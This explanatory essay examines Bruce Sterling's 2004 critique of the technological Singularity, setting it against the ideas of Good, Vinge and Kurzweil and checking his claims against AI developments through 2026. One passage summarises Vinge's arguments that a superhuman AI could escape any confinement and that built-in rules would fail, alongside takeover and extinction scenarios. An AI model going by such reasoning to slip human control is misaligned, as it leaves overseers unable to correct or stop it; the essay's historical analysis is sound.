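# Bruce Sterling's critique of the Singularity as a quasi-religious story

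## What idea of the Singularity was Sterling criticising?

The technological Singularity is the predicted point at which greater-than-human intelligence changes the world beyond what people today can foresee. That intelligence might belong to machines, enhanced humans or networks of both. A singularitarian is someone who expects the Singularity and usually wants to help bring it about safely. The American science fiction writer Bruce Sterling criticised the idea in a 2004 talk for the Long Now Foundation, a San Francisco organisation that promotes thinking in centuries, and in later essays. He argued that it was badly defined and followed the pattern of an old story about the end of the world. Scholars call teaching about the end of the world or of history, and what follows it, eschatology.

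The idea of the Singularity was about fifty years old when Sterling criticised it, and it had changed considerably. The two most important versions came from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. Both men expected machines to overtake people within a few decades, but they disagreed about what the evidence was and whether anybody could say anything useful about the world afterwards. An objection that seriously weakens one version can therefore fail to apply to the other.

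### Von Neumann and Good

The word comes from a private conversation that Ulam (1958) recalled in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. They had discussed the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Ulam gave no date for the conversation, and the wording is his own. Later writers have been careless in quoting von Neumann. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, printed Ulam's sentence as a quotation from him, and the foundation's page for Sterling's talk *The Singularity* (2004) attributes a different sentence to him, about change "beyond social control or even comprehension". Ulam's account doesn't mention thinking machines. Just before the singularity remark, it discusses the chance that humanity might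 lose interest in science.

The statistician I. J. Good added machines to the idea in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human being, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one, and so on. Good called this runaway series an "intelligence explosion". In his view, the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century, but nobody did.

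Good's argument is hard to fault, but it leaves open how quickly the machines would improve. Suppose the first machine needs two years to design its successor and each successor halves the time. The waits of 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ years and so on never add up to more than four years, so an unlimited number of generations would arrive within that time. That is a singularity in the mathematical sense, which SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry explains as a point where a graph veers off towards infinity and stops giving meaningful results. If every generation takes two years instead, the machines keep improving but never reach such a point. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress slows down.

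### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge taught at San Diego State University and wrote science fiction. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he lists an opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* for January 1983 as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity", though other accounts date the idea's first publication later (the foundation's page gives 1984, and Kurzweil cites a novel of 1986). Stewart Brand retells the novel's plot in *The Singularity*, a chapter of his 1999 book *The Clock of the Long Now*. A few people come out of devices that had isolated them from time and find everyone else gone. Working backwards, they learn that innovations which used to take years had begun to take months, then days, and then the record stops.

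*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a paper given at a NASA symposium in March 1993, made the idea famous. Vinge opened by saying that within thirty years "we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that the human era would end shortly after. Someone had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had already been promising this for thirty years, so he gave a range of dates for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." Saying what would surprise him is weaker than setting a deadline, but the range does have an end date, which is still four years away.

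Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent; large networks might do so together with their users; the interface between person and computer might become so close that the user counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three depend on hardware, and he based his predicted dates on its steady improvement. The number of routes also made him more confident. He thought human enhancement, which he called Intelligence Amplification, was probably easier than building a mind from nothing, because it starts from people, in whom evolution has already solved the hardest problems. A proof that computers cannot think would therefore not be enough to refute him, since it would leave at least one other route open.

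Vinge's account of what would follow the arrival of superhuman intelligence added a claim about speed to Good's intelligence explosion. He compared the change with the step from animals to people. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection lets them, whereas people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such trials much faster still would also create even better minds, "on a still-shorter time scale". Vinge argued for this acceleration by analogy and gave no calculation.

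Vinge also considered how he might be wrong. If single neurons computed far more than most people assumed, the hardware of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and in the early 2000s the performance curves would begin to level off. In *Technological Singularity*, a reprint with notes he had written in 2003, Vinge (2013) still found the 2005–2030 window reasonable but added what he considered the best argument against himself, that people might have the hardware and never manage to organise it. He put this as a half-joking law that the most a software system can achieve grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Under that law, each tenfold increase in hardware power adds the same fixed amount of improvement, so exponential growth in chip power yields only linear growth in what programs can do.

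Vinge's argument that the Singularity is unforeseeable began with his own trade. Science fiction writers who tried to extrapolate honestly found "an opaque wall across the future", and the wall was moving closer. The underlying claim is that a mind cannot predict what a much better mind will think of. A human mind running a million times faster would be only what he called weakly superhuman. Strong superhumanity would differ in kind, and to show the difference he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, which Elon University keeps in a collection of predictions, he said things were "completely unknowable beyond that point". This applied only to the aftermath, and he was quite willing to describe the approach, during which machines would take over higher and higher-level jobs. In *The Technological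 Singularity*, notes for a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) kept both his predicted time window and his claim that the aftermath was unknowable. Asked whether seventeen years had taught anyone more about life after the Singularity, he answered no.

Vinge was not happy about this prospect. He wrote that it could be "pretty bad", and named human extinction as one possibility and perhaps not the scariest. Minds of roughly human ability might survive as components inside larger ones. He did not believe anyone could confine a superhuman intelligence, because one that thought a million times faster than its captors would find a way out. He did not think built-in rules would work either, because strict rules would make a machine less capable and competitors would build unrestricted ones. He thought bans would also fail, because if such machines were possible, they would offer such a great military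 and economic advantage that a ban would only decide who got them first. Even the happy outcome troubled him. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), the slightly revised version of the paper, says that a mind of fixed size would come to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years, while a mind that kept growing might feel little kinship with the person it started as. He said he would be more comfortable watching these events from a thousand years away than from twenty.

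### Kurzweil's curve

Kurzweil's 2001 essay reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. His "law of accelerating returns" holds that an evolutionary process, biological or technological, uses the best methods of one stage to build the next, so progress compounds. Success then attracts more resources, which increases the rate of growth itself. Each technique eventually reaches its limits, but a new one replaces it and growth continues. As evidence, he plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. Performance per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. Integrated circuits were the fifth technique to sustain the trend. He expected their shrinkage, known as Moore's law, to end by 2019, but he expected the trend to continue. This last step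 is the weak part of his argument, because four successful transitions are encouraging but don't guarantee a fifth.

Kurzweil extended his argument from computing to progress in general, whose rate he said was doubling every decade. A century of progress at the 2001 rate would then take only 25 years, and the whole twenty-first century would hold about 20,000 years' worth. These figures are right if one counts by decades, with the first already running at double speed: 20 years of progress, then 40, then 80. Twenty-five years give 20 + 40 + half of 80, which is exactly 100, and ten decades give 20,460. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the century of progress takes about thirty years and the total is nearer 15,000, which hardly weakens his point. It is much less clear what a "year of progress" measures, since progress in general has no unit comparable to a computer's calculations per second.

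The dates most people now associate with Kurzweil come from *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), published the year after Sterling's talk. He predicted hardware and software for human-level intelligence by the end of the 2020s and the Singularity in 2045, when the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he kept 2029 as his date for human-level AI.

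An exponential curve has no special point at which anything breaks, and Kurzweil had written in 2001 that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture". AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs his date of 2045 for the Singularity as an extrapolation of hardware combined with a guess about how much machine computation it would take to disrupt human society. The date depends heavily on that guess. At one doubling a year, a threshold a thousand times lower or higher would move it ten years earlier or later.

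Kurzweil also thought he could predict what lay beyond Vinge's wall. He accepted the comparison with a black hole's event horizon, but pointed out that physicists draw conclusions about black holes without having been inside one. He argued that the overall power of information technology is predictable even though the success of a particular company or product is not, just as physicists can predict the behaviour of a gas without tracking each molecule. He predicted that robots the size of blood cells would clear disease from the body, solar energy would be cheap, people would live radically longer, and civilisation would remain human because people would merge with their machines. He acknowledged dangers, especially engineered viruses, but his tone is much more hopeful than Vinge's "pretty bad".

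Vinge's and Kurzweil's predictions could therefore fail in different ways. Vinge predicted one event by about 2030, declined to describe what followed, and needed the hardware trend mainly to date it. Kurzweil predicted a family of curves and many particulars, any of which could prove wrong independently. If the curves flatten, his case fails, while Vinge's event might only come later. Doubts about whether "intelligence" names a single thing that can increase without limit are most damaging to Good and Vinge, whose argument depends on surpassing it. Kurzweil could fall back on counting calculations, but he would then have to explain why calculations are intelligence. The complaint that believers claim to know too much about the world to come applies much more to Kurzweil than to Vinge.

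### Sterling and the Long Now Foundation

Sterling was a science fiction insider. Born in Texas in 1954, he helped to found cyberpunk, the 1980s movement that turned the genre towards computers, networks and the near future. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Sterling, Bruce* entry, he largely defined the movement's principles in his fanzine *Cheap Truth* before editing its best-known anthology, *Mirrorshades* (1986). His novel *Schismatrix* (1985) follows a posthuman solar system split between Shapers, who re-engineer their biology, and Mechanists, who prefer prosthetics. These approaches are close to two of Vinge's four routes, and the novel appeared eight years before the NASA paper. An earlier story from the same setting, "Swarm" (1982), has a hive mind that flourishes without intelligence and treats intelligent species as a disturbance that will burn itself out. Sterling later wrote near-future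 novels such as *Distraction* (1998), journalism about hackers, and *Tomorrow Now* (2002), a work of futurism that tries to envision the next fifty years, which would make little sense if he believed that an opaque wall hid the future. Vinge knew Sterling's fiction, and his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005) lists the story "Maneki Neko" as an illustration of the internet coming to life.

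The Long Now Foundation, whose emblem is a mechanical clock meant to run for ten thousand years, had its own reasons to want the idea examined. Brand, one of its founders, had seen the problem in 1999. He reported that some enthusiasts had even set a date for what they called the "techno-rapture", 2035 give or take a few years. If nobody can know anything about the world after 2035, planning for the year 2500 looks like a waste of effort. Brand's stronger point was that the prospect of the Singularity does damage whether or not it ever arrives, because people start to treat events a few decades away as unknowable rather than merely unknown, and haste "switches from a vice to a virtue".

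The reasoning he was describing has a gap, since people insure themselves against plenty of things they cannot foresee, and ignorance of the future can be a reason to keep options open. Brand seems to have thought something similar. He assumed that humanity would "somehow dodge it or finesse it", and that one way to do so was to warn early and build in correctives. But the difficulty was real, and Vinge himself ran into it. According to the Long Now Foundation's *What If the Singularity Does Not Happen*, when he spoke to the foundation in 2007 he had to work out a set of futures without a Singularity to have anything useful to tell an audience interested in the long term.

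## What did Sterling argue in 2004?

Sterling gave his talk, "The Singularity: Your Future as a Black Hole", in San Francisco on 11 June 2004. The recording, *Bruce Sterling on The Singularity*, runs an hour and sixteen minutes. The fullest written account is the summary Stewart Brand posted three days later, *Bruce Sterling* (2004), so most of Sterling's wording comes through Brand. Brand quoted loosely, as his version of von Neumann's remark shows, and he probably tidied Sterling's words too. A passage that one listener transcribed from the audio, in *Science Fiction Definition via Bruce Sterling*, rambles far more than anything in the summary.

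### Soon, sudden and irrevocable

Believers expected an event that would come fairly soon, happen suddenly and be impossible to undo. Sterling called this "an end-of-history notion" and, in Brand's account, added that like most such notions it was "showing its age". It was almost 2005, the start of Vinge's range of dates, and the world was still intelligible. Computer networks had accelerated wildly, but water networks hadn't, and a water shortage was on the way. Sterling seems to have been suggesting that enthusiasts had mistaken the acceleration of one industry for a general feature of history.

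Sterling's point about dates is weak. Vinge had said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005, so he expected the world to still be intelligible in 2004. It was still fair to look for early signs, because Vinge had listed some: radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster, and automation would finally cause the mass unemployment that people had long predicted. Sterling looked at the waterworks instead. That example is evidence against Kurzweil's claim that progress in general is speeding up, but much weaker evidence against Vinge, who needed runaway progress in only one area and expected it to speed up the rest. Even then, new waterworks would require someone to dig trenches, and it isn't obvious how much a superhuman mind could speed that up.

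### Dividing by zero

Sterling also complained that nobody had defined "intelligence", the word on which the whole idea depended. In Brand's account, he blamed "sci-fi handwaving around this magic term 'intelligence'". If you don't define your terms, Sterling said, "it is very easy to divide by zero and reach infinite exponential speed". A listener who described the talk that September in a discussion on the website MetaFilter, *One for the Copper Tops* (2004), also recalled the missing definition as a secondary but "non-trivial" point.

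Part of this charge can be checked with arithmetic. In the earlier example of Good's machines, the first wait is two years and each later wait is half the one before. Suppose also that each successor is twice as able as its predecessor. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers traces the halving to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky in 1996, both of whom reasoned that designers who run twice as fast finish in half the time. After n generations, 4 − 4/2ⁿ years have passed and ability is 2ⁿ times its starting level, so ability after t years is 4/(4 − t). That gives 2 after two years, 4 after three and 8 after three and a half. At four years the formula divides by zero, so Sterling's joke is literally true of this version.

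Curves of this shape have misled people before. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) recounts that in 1960 von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted such a curve to two thousand years of world population data, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026.

In the machine example, the infinity comes entirely from the shrinking waits. Keep the doubling of ability and the first wait of two years, change only the later waits, and the result is completely different:

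| Time each new generation takes | Ability after t years (first machine = 1) | Ability after 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| Half as long as the last | 4/(4 − t) | None: the formula breaks down at year 4 |
| Always two years | 2^(t/2) | 32,768 |
| Twice as long as the last | 1 + t/2 | 16 |

If the wait between doublings stays constant, the machines are 1,024 times as able after 20 years, but their ability never becomes infinite. If the waits lengthen so that ability grows linearly, the same 1,024-fold improvement takes 2,046 years. The result depends entirely on the assumption about feedback, which was mostly a guess in 2004.

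More recent models replace the guess with a threshold. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), growth depends on the return to research, which compares the gains from better AI with the rate at which new ideas get harder to find. If the return is above 1, growth keeps accelerating and the model reaches infinity in finite time. At exactly 1, growth settles at a constant rate, and below 1 it slows down. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) adds that self-improvement eventually stops if extra thinking cannot make up for a shortage of computing power.

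Ord (2026) argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that infinite growth is harder to get than such economic models suggest, because each cycle of the feedback loop takes time. Unless that time shrinks rapidly towards zero, no improvement per cycle is large enough to produce infinite growth. Suppose a new generation of machines arrives every two years, and ability improves by a factor of 2, then 4, then 8, and so on. After ten generations, the machines would be about 36 million billion times as able as the first, an absurdly large but still finite gain.

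None of this refutes Vinge or Kurzweil, because neither of their arguments requires anything to become infinite. Kurzweil (2005) worked through the equations for the growth of knowledge in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*. If knowledge grows at a rate proportional to its size, it grows exponentially. If the rate is proportional to its size raised to any power above one, such as its square, knowledge becomes infinite on a definite date. Kurzweil rejected this second kind of growth because matter and energy are apparently finite and because his data fitted a slower curve.

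Vinge's definition required even less, only the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. If the first machine in the table matches a person, the last machine in the slowest row is still sixteen times as able. But the change would not be as sudden as he expected, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". A steeper fall in returns would be a bigger problem for his argument. Chalmers considers a case in which a 10 per cent improvement in intelligence yields only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Compounded, those gains never exceed about 21 per cent, which is too little to bring about a new era.

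The complaint about meaning is harder to answer. Chalmers tried to restate the argument without the word "intelligence". His version needs one capacity that, when it increases, brings a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with more of it, and a second capacity that people care about and that rises with the first. Programming skill might be the first and some kind of reasoning the second. This is a good improvement, but somebody then has to show that the two rise together. Chalmers thought this was more plausible if the second capacity was the ability to do science than if it was the ability to be happy.

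In 2009, Amnon Eden and his colleagues began collecting academic work on the Singularity. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for a think tank called Sapience Project, Eden (2016) writes that the accounts they found disagreed about its causes, consequences and timescale. The accounts also disagreed about whether the superior minds would be machines or enhanced people, whether the Singularity was an event or a period, and even whether it had happened before. Eden grants that this raises doubts about whether the idea is coherent, but argues that all careful accounts share three features: superintelligence (an intelligence that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field), acceleration and discontinuity.

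That agreement is more limited than it looks. Eden himself reported that Good wrote about accelerating intelligence, Kurzweil about accelerating calculations per dollar, and others about accelerating economic growth. He also found that people use "singularity" for two scenarios, a machine takeover that they usually describe as a catastrophe and a human transcendence that they usually describe as a paradise. He admitted that it isn't clear what "artificial intelligence" means, partly because the tasks that count as difficult change as machines master them. Eden wanted people to take the subject seriously, so these are substantial concessions to Sterling.

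### Money, flattery and politics

Brand summarizes Sterling's economic argument in one sentence, saying that the Singularity felt like an idea from the dot-com bubble of the 1990s and had "no business model". Sterling presumably meant that large technologies get built when somebody expects to profit from them, and that a Singularity was unlikely because nobody had explained who would pay for it. He used the phrase again in his 2013 commentary for Edge. The argument had a gap from the start, because a Singularity could come about without anyone wanting it if people wanted each step towards it. Vinge had argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage.

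In Brand's account, Sterling then called the idea catnip for the intelligentsia and imitated their reaction: "Wow, if we smart guys were more like we already are, we'd be godlike." People who owe their position to being clever will enjoy a theory in which cleverness decides everything. That is a reason to discount their enthusiasm, though it isn't evidence about machines.

Sterling then argued that believing the Singularity is inevitable makes people politically useless. Believers, he said, saw no need to motivate voters, raise funds or persuade the press when they had "a mathematician's smooth line on a 2D graph". He said that, like people who write computer viruses, they were loosely associated, passionately focused, basically gentle and easy to round up.

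Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, provides some evidence for this, even though he became famous for his alarm about new technologies. In his essay for *Wired* (2000), Joy recalled reading Eric Drexler's book on nanotechnology, *Engines of Creation*, some years earlier and feeling calm. If that future was coming anyway, he "didn't feel pressed to solve so many problems in the present" and might as well enjoy life. But people who think a future is inevitable need not be passive about it. Vinge believed that if the Singularity could happen it would, and still insisted that people could influence how it began, just as small things set off an avalanche.

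In his talk, Sterling joked about a passage from Vinge's paper. Vinge had written that superhumanity was the essence of the Singularity, and that without it "we would get a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". According to Brand, Sterling replied that this sounded like "a great description of the current historical epoch". Vinge was describing a world in which no superhuman mind ever appears, so Sterling was telling his audience that the Singularity had already failed to arrive, though nobody in 2004 could tell whether it was still coming.

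### The bomb, LSD and computer viruses

Sterling looked for earlier events that resembled a Singularity and found three. The atomic bomb was sudden and world-changing, and people greeted it as the start of a hopeful new era. But in Brand's summary, "Mr. Atom turned out to be not our friend" and blended in with the world's other tools and problems. LSD felt as if it changed the world, but by 2004 it was "pretty much gone". Computer viruses multiplied exponentially on the internet. Brand doesn't report what Sterling thought became of them, but by then they were a nuisance that people lived with.

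The pattern is suggestive, but each case has only some of the features Vinge had in mind. The bomb was sudden, the drug altered minds and the viruses copied themselves. None could design a better version of itself, which the intelligence explosion depends on.

The bomb is also an awkward example of a technology the world absorbed, because it can still kill an enormous number of people. Joy's *Wired* essay treats it as a warning. The physicists kept working after Germany's defeat removed their original reason for building it, and they ran the first test despite a calculated three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. A plan to hand nuclear weapons work to an international agency went to the United Nations in 1946 and failed, and by 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs.

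### Five reactions to the Singularity

According to Brand, Sterling sorted people into five groups by how they reacted to the idea:

1. Most people didn't know about it and didn't care.
2. The "superbian" transhumanists were eager to become more than human.
3. The passive singularitarians waited for it to happen. Sterling called them "the Rapture of the Nerds", after the Christian belief that the faithful will be taken up to heaven.
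4. The "terrified handflapping apocalypse millennialists" expected a total and imminent transformation and dreaded it. He thought their numbers were dwindling, because they were too fashionable to stay frightened of the same apocalypse for long.
5. The resistance, or "Bill Joy killjoys", wanted to give up selected technologies.

Although Sterling thought the Singularity was nonsense, he sympathised with the people resisting it rather than those who didn't care. "Human cognition becoming industrialized is something I actually worry about," he said. Brand doesn't record what he meant, but the natural reading is that companies might mass-produce and standardise thinking, as factories had done with manual work, which could happen without any Singularity.

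The resistance wanted relinquishment, Joy's proposal to give up research into certain technologies because they are too dangerous. His definition, quoted in a news report on the website of IATP, an American policy institute, included limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His precedent was the US government's decision to abandon biological weapons, and he thought that checking compliance would require scientists to adopt strict codes of ethics. Joy explained in his essay that he mainly feared self-replication. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, an engineered organism, a microscopic machine or a robot might make copies of itself.

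Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied that these technologies were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better answer. Eden later objected that a ban would push AI research into private labs that nobody monitored. Sterling's sympathy for Joy is also hard to reconcile with his own economic argument. Joy was frightened partly because corporations were developing these technologies for their "clear commercial uses" and the inventions were the most lucrative ever seen. If the Singularity had no business model, as Sterling argued, there was much less to resist.

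### How to stop a runaway technology

Sterling next asked how people could slow an approaching Singularity to a manageable pace if they wanted to. Brand reports three methods. The mildest was to change what scientists admire, so that prestige went to responsible restraint instead of the most dangerous new discovery. A "Relinquishment Nobel" could reward such restraint. This proposal is close to Joy's codes of ethics.

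Another method was to destroy the prestige of science by commercialising it, until researchers were mercenaries, "put-upon Dilberts" (after the comic-strip office worker) or "top-secret mandarins". Sterling admitted that this would still be dangerous and could easily backfire, because the profit motive was helping to drive the technologies that worried Joy.

The last method depended on a disaster. If a Singularity technology levelled a few cities, the survivors might accept a world government that kept everyone under intense surveillance and repressed suspect technologies and the people who made them. Sterling thought most societies were already anti-science and would see this as confirming their view of the world. He acted out the arrest with the line "Into the steel cage, Mr. Singularity." He then allowed that the response might be milder, and that benevolent non-governmental organisations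 might handle it entirely.

It is hard to tell how much of this was comedy, but it answers Vinge's claim that competition makes a ban useless. A world government would have no rivals to race against, and scientists would be less eager to race if they admired different things. The MetaFilter listener in *One for the Copper Tops* thought the key point of the talk was that the theory assumes a lot of people and institutions will let a Singularity happen. Sterling's examples, which range from a new prize to a police state, show that they might not.

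### An ordinary life afterwards

Sterling also described what the world would be like after some kind of Singularity, though he accepted that describing it was "formally unthinkable." In Brand's summary, the inhabitants wouldn't feel that they were "post" anything, most things would seem banal to them, and people would still die. There would be several Singularities on different schedules, they would keep coming, and it would all be messy.

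Sterling had made the central claim two years earlier in *Tomorrow Now*. *Histories of the Future*, Shaviro's (2003) review of the book, quotes its line that "the posthuman condition is banal". In Sterling's view, that condition is astounding only by human standards, and by their own standards posthumans are "just as bored and frustrated as humans ever were". The book also gives a reason to expect change to continue. A genetic upgrade that parents bought for their child at birth would soon be out of date, like Windows 95 after people had moved on to Windows XP.

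People get used to almost anything, so this is plausible as long as some people survive. Sterling assumed they would, but in the worst of Vinge's outcomes nobody does. He had considered real catastrophes in an online discussion of his book (Lebkowsky and Sterling, 2003, *Bruce Sterling*). He conceded that a full-scale nuclear war might conceivably kill everybody, but thought people had exaggerated the prospect. He expected a holocaust instead, and the next morning "somebody still wakes up and has to find breakfast".

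In the 2004 talk, as Brand put it, Sterling treated runaway technology both as "a genuine threat worth alleviating" and as "a fond fantasy worth cruel dismemberment". That is less dismissive than the talk's reputation, which owes a lot to his flat statement in the later Edge commentary that the Singularity is "just not happening". In the passage that survives in *Science Fiction Definition via Bruce Sterling*, he joked that a Singularity makes "very little sense" except in a novel, where it can bend the plot any way the author likes, as the gods did at Troy. But he also said that Vinge had done a great thing, because in science fiction it matters more to be "fruitfully mistaken than dully accurate".

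Sterling offered a different attitude to time in place of the Singularity. He told his audience that "the loss of the future is becoming acute", and that the most effective political actors on the planet were suicide bombers, who didn't want to face another day. He said people needed a motivating vision of what comes next, and needed to know that more would happen after that. In Brand's account, he called the future "a process not a destination" and "a verb, not a noun". He objected to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* on the same grounds in his discussion with Lebkowsky. He admired the novel as satire, but thought its world "has no future of its own" because knowledge has stopped expanding and nothing is developing.

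## How have Sterling's reasons for doubt fared?

Sterling kept returning to the Singularity after 2004, often while talking about something else. He was most dismissive in 2013, and by January 2026 he was admitting that he hadn't foreseen today's AI. Much of what he said in between was specific enough to check.

### Melodrama

In *On Radical Evolution*, a speech to ethnographers who work for businesses, Sterling (2011) discussed four technologies that the writer Joel Garreau thought might transform human nature: genetics, robotics, information technology and nanotechnology. He split each into its melodrama, its policy problems and what was likely to happen. For genetics, the melodrama was a superbaby who grows up to conquer the world, and the likely outcome was yogurt full of engineered bacteria. For robotics, the melodrama was an android husband, and he expected something more like a robot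 vacuum cleaner that Google steers over the internet. For information technology, the melodrama was artificial intelligence, because science fiction writers "always try to construe technologies as dramatic actors".

He named many real problems with information technology, including financial crises and political extremism, but none of them involved intelligent machines. Fifteen years later AI was ordinary office software, so he had put it in the wrong group. His method was better than his conclusion. He told the ethnographers to ignore abstract speculation and watch the places where people were already pushing the limits, such as sport, the military, medicine for disabled people and laboratories. His rule, "If it doesn't work in the lab, then it's still sci-fi," is a good one for sceptics who periodically check what works in the lab.

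Sterling also repeated his 2004 prediction that the future would feel ordinary, with hairline cracks in the human condition rather than "a sudden blinding tsunami". His example was Silvio Berlusconi, Italy's 74-year-old prime minister, who had boasted on a tapped phone line of sleeping with eight women in one night. Sterling assumed that potency drugs had helped. In his account, the drugs and the wiretap had paralysed the Italian government, but nobody discussed this as a case of technology changing what people are.

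### "It's just not happening"

Two years later the website Edge (2013) asked scientists and writers what people should worry about, and Sterling used his four-paragraph answer to say that the Singularity wasn't one of those things. He wrote that the idea had "lost its conceptual teeth". Its chief evangelist, Kurzweil, had just taken what Sterling saw as an ordinary engineering job at Google, and Sterling argued that a commercial company like Google was not going to pay for the end of the human era. "It's just not happening," he wrote. "All the symptoms are absent."

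| What Sterling claimed in 2013 | How the claim stood in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A Singularity has no business model | Wrong about the steps towards one |
| No major power group wants one | Wrong, unless wanting one means wanting a catastrophe |
| All the symptoms are absent | Wrong |
| Hardware isn't accelerating beyond control | Right, but less important than he thought |
| Machines are no closer to self-awareness than in the 1960s | Unsettled |
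| People aren't absorbing the technology they have | Partly right |
| The Singularity isn't happening | Open, since Vinge's range of dates runs to 2030 |

### Money and power

The replies that January disputed Sterling's argument about the business model. Dvorsky (2013), in *Bruce Sterling Thinks Artificial Intelligence Has Jumped the Shark*, quoted the journalist Kevin Drum, who was "genuinely stonkered" by Sterling's answer. Drum thought that if true AI never came, it would be because it was technically out of reach, certainly not because nobody saw any money in it. Dvorsky, a futurist, added that one leading researcher valued the move from keyword search to real question answering at about a trillion dollars. He also expected the Pentagon to refuse to let other countries get ahead, and academic scientists to keep working on the problem whether or not it paid. Sterling had treated Kurzweil's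 job at Google as a sign that the prophet had settled down. Dvorsky thought Google had hired Kurzweil to help build a rival to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, and he expected that sort of product to lead to more powerful AI.

Dvorsky was right about the money. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. Revenue isn't profit, and a bubble can generate plenty of it, but Sterling had said there was no business model at all. Customers pay for chatbots and coding tools, which gives companies a reason to build better ones. Drum had said in 2013 that any Singularity would be "a natural evolution of AI" and wouldn't need its own business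 plan.

The claim that nobody powerful wanted a Singularity has held up even worse. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that OpenAI was a superintelligence research company before anything else and that "the takeoff has started". Yet he also wrote that "wonders become routine, and then table stakes", which is more or less what Sterling had told the Long Now audience about the banality of posthuman life.

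Sterling came across another example himself. Each January he and the writer Jon Lebkowsky hold a public conversation on the WELL, an online community. In *State of the World 2026 with Bruce Sterling and Jon Lebkowsky* (2026), he described a 91-page document from a Chinese science forum in Tengchong. Artificial superintelligence came first among its ten visions for 2049, ahead of household robots and flying cars. "I think it's a manifesto," Sterling wrote, rather than state propaganda or even hype. Another participant could not confirm the forum's grand attendance figures, so its importance is uncertain. Sterling did not mention that he had once said no major power group was interested.

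Sterling's claim is defensible if taken literally. He denied that Google would finance an "eschatological cataclysm", and no company intends to fund one. Altman and the Tengchong forum both promise something pleasant. But Vinge's Singularity only requires superhuman minds, and people can build those while hoping for the best. If wanting a Singularity has to include wanting the disaster, Sterling's claim is true, but it gives no reason to expect that the disaster won't happen. He also supplied a motive besides money in another essay, excerpted on the website (Roughly) Daily, where he wrote that everybody who works on AI does it "to feel transcendent".

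### The missing symptoms

Sterling's main example of a missing symptom was hardware, which he said was not on an exponential runway "beyond all hope of control". In 2011 he had expected chips to keep accelerating. The two statements are compatible because chips can improve quickly without anyone losing control of them, which is roughly what happened. He also thought phones connected to the cloud had little in common with the artificial minds people had imagined in the 1990s. That contrast looks weak now that large AI models run in the cloud.

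The stronger evidence against Sterling is what AI systems can do. Mazeika and colleagues, in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2, and about 21 per cent each for its own Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A pass rate can exaggerate progress, because a modest improvement may be enough for a model to pass on many more projects, and the best model still fails on most of them. Even so, a rise from one project in forty to two in five within thirteen months is the kind of symptom Sterling said was absent.

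On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude. Sloan (2026), in *The human voice*, praised Alpöge's announcement as "so clearly and beautifully human", but the mathematics was less human. Alpöge guided the approach, but Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

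This is superhuman work, but it doesn't make Claude an ultraintelligent machine in Good's sense. Sterling had noticed how uneven these systems were. In Sterling and Lebkowsky's *State of the World 2025* (2025), he described a video of two expensive chatbots playing chess against each other and inventing moves so absurd that no human could lose that way. A program built for chess, he added, would crush "an army of a thousand of you". Impressive results in one field are therefore poor evidence of ability in another.

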